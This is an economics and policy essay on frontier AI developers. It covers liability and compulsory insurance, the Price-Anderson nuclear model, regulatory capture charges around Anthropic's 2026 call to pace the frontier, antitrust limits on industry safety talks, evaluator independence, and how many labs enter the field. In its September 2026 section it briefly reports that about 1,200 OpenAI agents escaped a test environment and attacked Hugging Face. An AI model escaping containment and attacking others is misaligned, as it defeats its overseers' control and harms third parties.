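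Trout checked which developers could have paid $20 billion in mid-2025, a sum he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors for more money. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $2 billion and has since grown about fortyfold, so inability to pay is now mostly a problem for newcomers.

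He also doubts that a lack of assets explains much of the risk the leading companies take. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because they believe they are racing for something far more valuable.

### Compulsory insurance as an entry condition

A legislature can require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital or to buy insurance, so that they face the full cost of the harm they risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two and finds that the best capital requirement is always lower than the full amount of the possible harm. This is because a capital requirement excludes the parties with the fewest assets, and some of them would have done more good than harm.

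Insurance lets a company with few assets develop frontier AI if it can afford the premium. Suppose the insurer charges three times the expected loss, or $30 million a year for the $10 billion risk. If the insurer can verify that the start-up uses the $1 million safeguard, it will halve the premium, which gives the start-up a good reason to buy the safeguard. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the premium stays the same, and insurance may make the start-up less careful because the insurer pays for an accident. Shavell shows that a capital requirement can work better than mandatory insurance in that case. Trout accepts that insurers may have to judge AI developers by crude measures such as size and sector, although insurers could also refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards.

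An insurance premium of $30 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year and 60 percent for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company would have to close or find investors willing to wait a long time for a return, although the insurance requirement sets no limit on the number of developers.

The comparison assumes that both companies are equally dangerous. If risk grew in proportion to sales, the smaller company would pay $50,000, which is also 0.1 percent of its revenue. Proportional risk is a reasonable assumption for bad advice or a faulty customer-service tool, because more users mean more accidents. It is a poor assumption for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a thief can do as much harm with a model that has a thousand customers as with one that has a billion. A small company that builds products on someone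 else's model should therefore pay little, but a small company that trains its own frontier model might pay nearly as much as OpenAI.

Real premiums could be much higher than the 0.3 percent in this example, where $30 million buys $10 billion of cover. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost around 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount each year, and he expects little cover to be available much beyond $500 million. At 6 percent, $10 billion of cover would cost $600 million a year, enough to push out the fourth developer in the earlier free-entry example.

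Trout proposes requiring about $2 billion of cover or more, which at those rates would cost at least $120 million to $200 million a year. The leading developers could afford that. For a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which spends about $333 million a year on AI, the insurance would raise that spending by 36 to 60 percent. Trout would apply the rule only to the few developers at the very frontier, and suggests that if it also covered smaller ones, the required amount could depend on how active they are.

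### Oil drillers in Texas

The best evidence on how mandatory insurance affects an industry comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement led small firms to produce less and cause much less environmental damage, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry, while large drillers broke water-protection rules about as often as before.

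Texas's insurance requirement for drillers removed the careless firms first, and supporters of fewer AI developers would welcome the same outcome in AI. But insurers in Texas could look up each driller's safety record. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind that AI insurance proposals address, so insurers have no comparable record for AI developers and may charge a careful start-up as much as a reckless one.

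### What insurers cover now

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that an industry body, the Insurance Services Office, filed standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. It also reports that large insurers such as WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial filed their own exclusions, and that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. The paper considers exclusions a healthy correction of mispriced policies, but warns that insurers who leave the market learn nothing about the risk and have no clear way back.

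Specialist policies are replacing some of the lost cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the following:

| Provider | Customers or limit | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Up to $25 million | April 2025; limit raised in January 2026 |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million, tied to the company's own audit standard | July 2025 |
| Testudo | Mid-sized companies | January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small and medium-sized businesses | March 2026 |

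The largest limit in the table would cover half a percent of a $10 billion loss. Trout points out that existing policies also almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Catastrophes are therefore largely uninsured. If Congress required $2 billion of cover and let companies prove that they could pay from their own funds instead of buying insurance, Google and Meta could comply immediately. A start-up with $2 billion in the bank could also comply, but it could not then spend that money on training.

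### Proposals for stricter liability

Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law has two gaps, because victims must prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages much easier to obtain, because a disaster that bankrupts whoever caused it or kills most people will never lead to full compensation. He therefore wants courts to "pull forward" the liability for such disasters, as he writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

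In a hypothetical case, a model causes $50 million of damage, and experts testify that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss from that risk was $1 billion, and the court would add that amount to the compensation as punitive damages. Anthropic earns $1 billion in less than five days, but most start-ups would go bankrupt. Weil would also set insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a talk notice on Harvard College's website (2026). California and New York don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that rule as well.

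Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI. Under his plan, judges and juries would have to put a price on disasters that didn't happen, and it is hard to see how two courts would reach similar figures.

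Trout would stop the largest companies from insuring themselves through subsidiaries known as captives. If Google and Microsoft insured themselves, too few developers would remain to support an insurance market. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and if they did not, he would force insurance companies to share the risk. In either case, a single insurer would almost certainly cover the whole industry.

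He regards this monopoly as good for safety, since one insurer would benefit from all the safety research it paid for. But it could be a serious obstacle for a newcomer, which would have to reveal its security arrangements and plans to an insurer that its competitors own and that could set its premium. Congress could reduce the danger by making the mutual accept any developer that meets published conditions.

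*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Several such bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting customers through lax standards.

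If certification costs $10 million a year and saves a frontier start-up $20 million in premiums, the start-up gains. A small company that pays $50,000 for insurance has little need for certification and wouldn't apply. But business customers might come to expect the certificate, and a start-up that couldn't afford it would then lose sales as well as legal protection. Ball's plan also shifts risk from developers to misuse victims, who would have to sue a user who may have no money.

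### Bills and laws since 2025

Two Senate bills would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers who publish technical information about their tools from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use those tools. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their makers in federal court.

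A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model. California has gone less far, but since January 2026 a defendant there can't avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and makes producers of defective software, including AI, pay for injuries and property damage without proof of negligence.

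None of these measures requires insurance, so a developer with few assets can still avoid paying most of a large claim by going bankrupt. The measures' cost to a developer should rise mainly with the number of people using its models, so OpenAI and Google would pay more than a newcomer.

### Price-Anderson and nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined mandatory insurance with a limit on liability. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and private insurers could cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress originally promised $500 million of public money on top of $60 million of private insurance, and capped the industry's liability at the total.

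Reactor owners now provide the money themselves. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that they buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute, wherever it happened. The American Nuclear Society puts the total from both sources at about $16.1 billion per accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors, so the owners would contribute about $164 million per reactor. They would pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims might wait almost seven years for the last of the money. No accident, including Three Mile Island, has yet cost more than the private insurance covered.

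*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the cap lets victims receive compensation quickly but does not limit the harm. Congress must approve any payment above the cap.

It is hard to tell how many companies the act brought into the industry. The NRC says the cap encouraged private investment, and utilities ordered many reactors in the following years. But the cap was still in place when orders collapsed in 1975. All of America's commercial reactors have operated under the act, so economists cannot compare them with reactors that operated without it. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the cap at only about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1 percent of the cost of the electricity, which suggests it has little effect on whether a company builds a reactor today. It probably mattered more in 1957, when nobody knew how often reactors would fail.

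A liability cap mostly helps companies with a lot to lose, because a start-up that could declare bankruptcy already has a limit on what it can pay. For small operators, compulsory insurance is a greater burden than liability. The Price-Anderson Act eases that burden by applying its $500 million insurance requirement and shared pool only to nuclear reactors above 100 megawatts.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes modeling AI liability on the nuclear system. Frontier developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of negligence, up to a cap that could be around $200 billion. They would also have to carry insurance. He argues that compulsory insurance would lower premiums by putting every developer in the pool. He acknowledges that liability would create barriers to entry, but cites research suggesting that the industry will become concentrated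 anyway.

An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If the seven American frontier developers in the generous count shared the $15.6 billion second layer equally, each could owe $2.2 billion for an accident at a rival's laboratory. Contributions could depend on size instead, but the established developers would still have a strong reason to worry about a careless newcomer. In nuclear power, shared risk led to effective self-policing. When one utility ignored an industry body's warnings, the body took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost his job. A similar body for AI could be as useful, though its members would also be deciding how to treat their future competitors.

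### Audits and liability compared

A September column in Townhall argues that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of an audit, while "liability scales with what a product does". The columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of the column. The point about audits agrees with the earlier estimate that a $100 million compliance bill would burden a smaller developer far more than it would OpenAI.

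Liability costs for everyday harm grow with the number of users, since a developer with a thousand times as many users can expect far more claims. This doesn't hold for catastrophes that depend on what a model can do, and it doesn't hold at all for insurance if the law requires every developer to buy the same amount. At Trout's rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a newcomer more than the $100 million compliance bill. Defending a lawsuit also costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

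If Congress tied the required insurance coverage to sales, a start-up with few customers and a dangerous model would be badly underinsured. Tying it to the model's capability would protect victims better, and fewer start-ups could afford to compete. A large insurance requirement would therefore reduce the number of developers more than strict liability alone. But until insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, the requirement would drive out the poorest companies, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

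## The regulatory capture objection

An insurance requirement that drives out the poorest developers also protects the richest ones, and many critics think the richest ask for regulation for that reason. They call this regulatory capture, in which rules or agencies meant to protect the public come to serve the industry. The term covers three different claims: that companies seek rules to block rivals, that rules block rivals regardless of intent, and that officials come to depend on the companies they oversee. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when the others are false.

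### Stigler's theory and the airlines

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. One of the most valuable things a government can give an industry is control over who may enter it.

Companies usually win such contests because each has a lot at stake, while the public's losses are spread across many people. In the earlier market of size 100, cutting the number of developers from four to three raises each survivor's yearly profit from $0.5 billion to $2.75 billion. Customers lose about $3.9 billion a year, but if there are 100 million of them, each loses about $39, and few people would write to Congress over that amount.

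One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) correctly notes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, an airline on the main long-distance routes. The 1938 law gave permits to 16 airlines that were already flying, and mergers had reduced them to ten by 1978. The board received 79 applications from would-be entrants from 1950 to 1974 and granted none, though it did license small airlines for local routes after the Second World War.

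The Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare regulated and unregulated fares. Airlines that flew only inside California or Texas charged roughly half as much as regulated carriers over similar distances. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that the median fare had fallen by almost 40 percent since 1980, after inflation. Better aircraft would probably have lowered fares somewhat even without deregulation.

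Many new airlines started after 1978, but most of them failed or were bought by larger ones. Four companies now carry more than two-thirds of domestic traffic. American, Delta and United held permits dating from 1938, and Southwest began as one of the airlines that flew only within Texas. Ending the Civil Aeronautics Board's control made flying cheaper but did not create a market of many firms, so the board was only one cause of concentration.

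The airlines also gained less from protection than Stigler's theory suggests. The board set fares but not the number of flights, so carriers competed by running more flights with half-empty planes, which used up much of the profit. AI developers protected by a cap might similarly spend their extra profits on larger training runs, which is the opposite of what supporters of a cap want.

### The argument over licenses

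Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, called the lobbying for AI licenses regulatory capture in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They were concerned about dependence on a few licensed companies as well as competition. If only those companies could build the best models, they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted academics, companies and nonprofit groups to develop and evaluate advanced models together. They estimated that one of the best open models of the time had cost less than $1 million to train. A frontier model now costs far more than a university can spend, so outsiders can realistically evaluate one but not build one.

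Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, based his objection to AI licensing on the history of radio licenses. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he called a license an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Broadcasters originally had duties of fairness and diversity in return for their licenses, but the industry gradually got these weakened or removed. Wheeler argued that the licenses gave broadcasters economic power, which they turned into political power. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though his conclusion did not favor them.

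Wheeler proposed a new federal agency that would set standards for the effects of all AI systems, not only the largest. This would avoid giving a few companies a privileged status, but it would also impose fixed costs on small companies. If legislators exempt small companies, they invite the opposite complaint, that government approval has become a mark of distinction for large ones.

However, license holders don't always control the agency that licenses them. The FCC, for example, eventually ended its two-carrier limit on cellular service, though the change was slow compared with the pace of AI development.

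### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed three steps:

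- Independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democracies would then negotiate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei acknowledged that an agreement between competitors would be legally difficult and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him within days.

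WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump replied by asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Stigler had answered this question 50 years earlier. Leaders may well ask for regulation if it costs their rivals more than it costs them.

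In October 2025, David Sacks described Anthropic's lobbying as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that in August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to a motor vehicle office where every model would have to wait in line. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own interest in light regulation.

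After Amodei's essay, Sacks told the two leading companies to slow down on their own if they were afraid of their models. Either could legally do so but would risk losing its position to the other. In the same post, quoted by Townhall, Sacks advised them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, which sounds like an agreement that might need an exemption.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. His best precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three companies as recognized rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies for ratings. Gomez notes that there were still three agencies 25 years later, and that they later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The commission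 recognized a few others in between, but mergers absorbed them. Congress created an open registration process in 2006, yet the original three still issue the great majority of ratings.

Gomez also has commercial reasons to object. Cohere agreed in April to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, in a deal that Fortune (2026) links to a technology alliance between Canada and Germany. He might benefit if governments looked for alternatives to the big American laboratories, but that doesn't weaken his account of the rating agencies.

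### Why regulation plus an exemption worries officials

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson objected mainly to companies asking for both things at once. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He added that this sounded like "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

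In the free-entry model, a barrier to entry combined with an agreement not to compete is worse than either alone. If the four developers in the market of 100 agreed to act like one seller, they would together earn $25 billion a year instead of $16 billion, or $6.25 billion each. Without a barrier, those profits would attract newcomers. If the newcomers joined the agreement, entry would continue until seven companies shared the $25 billion, and each would earn $3.57 billion, barely more than its fixed cost of $3.5 billion. With a barrier but no agreement, the four would still compete, and each would keep $0.5 billion a year after its fixed cost. With both, each would keep $2.75 billion.

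Amodei asked for conversations about safety, not prices, so this example is a worst case. But an agreement to slow down could also raise profits, because the developers would save money on training. If each developer's fixed cost fell to 2.5, the four would keep 1.5 each. A fifth company could then enter profitably, since it would earn 2.8 before paying that fixed cost. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would therefore help their pursuers, while one that bound every serious competitor would protect the leaders. The American Conservative quotes Amodei preferring regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", including unwilling ones. He has a good safety reason for including them, since one company that kept racing could ruin the agreement, but it would also prevent that company from overtaking Anthropic.

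### What antitrust law already allows

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to develop products more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. However, competitors may jointly ask the government for regulation, even if they hope to gain from it, so Anthropic and OpenAI could lawfully lobby for a slowdown that they might not be allowed to agree on privately.

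Sharing technical information is much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, cites a 2014 Justice Department and FTC statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to be an antitrust problem. Talks about vulnerabilities, incidents and defenses fit that model, unlike talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development.

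Officials from both parties doubt that companies need a new exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, think existing law is sufficient. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

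The companies still have reason to want more legal certainty. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration in advance, but its approval would not stop a state or a private company from suing. Holland & Knight adds that existing safe harbors for joint research give only partial protection.

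Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, about cyber or biological threats, and about Chinese attempts to steal their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the text had been added to the annual defense bill. As described, the exemption would not let companies agree on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

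The Banks-Schiff exemption would create little risk of capture if every developer could join the information exchange. A broad exemption would be harder to police, because regulators would have to decide whether developers had agreed to a delay as a precaution or to save money.

### What the lobbying record shows

If large AI companies wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors, they should generally support it, but they have not done so consistently. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic later backed milder laws in California, New York and Illinois.

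OpenAI now supports the FRONTIER Act and a bipartisan Senate proposal on catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Representative Trahan's office, the legislation would put three states' frontier safety laws under federal control. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer one federal law to several state laws, so OpenAI's support need not mean that it now favors strict rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits.

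The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, compared with less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic.

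Meta could afford compliance more easily than Anthropic, yet it has opposed far more AI regulation. A company's products seem to affect its position on regulation at least as much as its size does. Rules that require developers to control their models after release are harder on Meta, which has published the parameters of many of its models, than on a company that keeps them private. This is evidence against the idea that the whole industry wants rules as a barrier to entry, but it is compatible with the charge that Anthropic wants them for that reason.

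It is harder to establish whether Anthropic is sincere. It had an obvious commercial interest in the September debate because it was preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of $2 trillion, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Townhall suggests that government-built barriers would be valuable to a company that has never made an annual profit. But a warning can be both true and profitable, and the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of Anthropic's motives.

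Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its motives than its statements. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model do what its developers intend). It also planned to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to help develop future ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) compares this wait with the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Anthropic is therefore slowing down a little on its own, while asking for a wait four to six times as long if its competitors must observe it too. One would expect this both from a company that worries about safety but fears falling behind and from one that wants to hold its rivals back.

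Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, and Townhall had noted that the first essay did not mention liability. Amodei answered in his second essay that following the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wrote that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, but Anthropic's private draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts.

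Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* cites safety experts who say the proposals would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Weak rules can also be a form of capture, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive" when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep rivals out. Both criticisms could be right if a law imposed expensive paperwork on newcomers but did not stop dangerous models.

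In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a standard of proof that most accusers don't meet. They require evidence of what policy would serve the public, that the actual policy shifted away from it toward the industry's interests, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. No federal frontier AI law existed as of early December 2026, so nobody could yet show that one had shifted in this way.

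### Whether evaluators can be independent

Officials can come to depend on AI companies even when a law is well written, because the companies know more about their models than any regulator does. Evaluators could reduce that advantage, but only if they don't also depend on the companies.

The dispute centers on METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, has helped fund METR. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

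METR mainly answers that it takes no money from AI companies, a position The American Conservative acknowledges. Shared donors and friends could still influence its judgment, but none of the critics cited here identifies a finding that METR softened for Anthropic. METR's critical report on the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of its independence from Anthropic, because the report concerned Anthropic's largest competitor.

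Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator for a reported $1 billion over five years. An organization that earns $200 million a year from a company has a much more direct reason to avoid offending it.

Amodei would let embedded evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control, except that the company could remove sensitive information. It could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the commitment but reports that the labs have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company that controls access can limit what evaluators learn, even if it doesn't censor their reports.

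Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside banks, a precedent with a mixed record. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a dismissed New York Fed examiner, released recordings of colleagues hesitating to challenge Goldman Sachs. The Fed denied that it had been lenient. Daily contact gives examiners more information but can also make them sympathize with the people they examine, so bank regulators move examiners between institutions.

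Better evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work other inspectors spot-checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Spot checks would be harder in AI, because judging whether a model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke, but letting companies choose their auditors creates the same problem.

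### Rules that are harder to capture

The history of airlines, rating agencies and auditors suggests several safeguards. Some of the 2026 proposals already include them.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that increase with a developer's size | Fixed costs deter newcomers | The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, while Anthropic's framework has one threshold |
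| Yearly review of thresholds | Old thresholds begin to cover small companies | Anthropic proposes it |
| Open criteria for assessors, and yearly checks on their supply | A few assessors become gatekeepers | The FRONTIER Act provides for licensing and a yearly study |
| Officials assign assessors and pay them from a common fund | Assessors try to please their clients | The FRONTIER Act lets developers retain their own, and Anthropic's draft lets them pay directly |
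| No protection from lawsuits for companies that comply | Formal compliance replaces care | Amodei's November essay supports it |
| A limited antitrust exemption open to all developers | Safety talks become a way to divide the market | The Banks-Schiff bill limits the subjects |

The most important gap is in how assessors are assigned, because a developer that can choose its assessor can also replace a strict one. Congress could let the Commerce Department assign assessors at random and rotate them every few years. That would also stop an established developer from hiring most of the qualified assessors before a newcomer needs one.

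The size thresholds address much of the concern that rules would stifle start-ups. Townhall warns that Anthropic would meet a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not. But under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, a company below the threshold could still operate and would avoid the heavier duties. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, although Anthropic's single threshold would help a mid-sized company trying to reach the frontier less than the FRONTIER Act's tiers would.

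*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests judging any proposal partly by whether it could concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. If automated AI research became dangerous, the paper proposes encouraging companies to move resources away from the riskiest work, which would slow that work without requiring any developer to leave the field.

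Independent enforcement also helps limit regulatory capture. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic one day after AI leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House. An agency that depended on the companies would have been less likely to investigate them, although the investigation may not lead to a penalty.

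### When fewer developers is the aim

These safeguards assume that the government wants newcomers to have a fair chance. If it wants fewer developers, keeping newcomers out is the policy's purpose, so no one can tell from a fall in their number whether the policy has worked or the industry has captured it. The government would have to explain why safety requires a smaller field and how small it should be. Even Ferguson, who worries about barriers to entry, declined in August to say whether four or five major laboratories were enough for competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

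A government can limit the number of developers without letting them keep the resulting profits. In the earlier example with a cap of three, charging each developer $2.5 billion a year would take most of its $2.75 billion profit and still leave all three in business. If the government instead gave the places to the current leaders permanently and for free, it would protect their profits as well as limit their number.

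## Whether a reduced field stays small

A government that has cut the number of frontier developers, and perhaps taxed away the profits of those that remain, still has to deal with new entrants. Researchers leave to found their own laboratories, rich companies enter the field, and foreign developers catch up. Other developers give up or sell themselves, and the number settles where entries and exits balance.

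### Arrivals and departures

The number of extra developers that a rule has to keep out is roughly

attempts per year × share that reach the frontier × years they stay there

Suppose three serious laboratories start each year, one in six reaches the frontier, and those that do stay for six years. One newcomer then reaches the frontier about every two years, so there are three after about six years. From then on, each arrival replaces a departure and the number of newcomers stays at three.

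Halving the rate of attempts to enter, the share that succeed or the average time a developer stays would halve the long-run size of the field, so a government can act on any of the three. It can also shrink the field slowly by blocking newcomers without removing existing developers, much as the number of American banks has fallen. If today's thirteen developers lasted six years each, about two would leave every year.

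The number of attempts to enter the market depends partly on how many firms remain. In the earlier market of size 100, an outsider can earn $0.5 billion a year after its fixed cost if a merger leaves three firms, and $2.75 billion if it leaves only two.

### Laboratories that staff leave to found

The best-known spin-off is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. The table lists Anthropic and ten other well-funded laboratories whose founders came mainly from leading developers. The funding figures are approximate and do not all cover the same period.

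| Laboratory | Founded | Founders came from | Funding | Frontier developer in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | $0.7 billion by 2022, far more since | Yes |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | $0.2 billion | No; Google hired its founders in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | OpenAI, Google | $0.4 billion | No; Amazon hired its founders in 2024 |
| Inflection | 2022 | Google DeepMind | $1.5 billion | No; Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
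| Mistral | 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | €2.8 billion by September 2025 | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | No public product |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in 2025 | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | $2 billion in 2025 | No |
| Humans& | 2025 | Anthropic, xAI, Google | $0.5 billion | No |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta | $1 billion | No |
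| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025–26 | Google DeepMind | $1 billion | No |

Adding xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 with researchers from several of these companies, gives twelve attempts in six years, or two a year, and two lasting successes, or one in six. The estimate is rough because the list leaves out smaller laboratories and the four youngest companies have had little time to succeed or fail. Mistral, the most prominent of the others, was well behind with its Medium 3 model of May 2025. Epoch AI scored that model at 135 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and scored OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, at 147.

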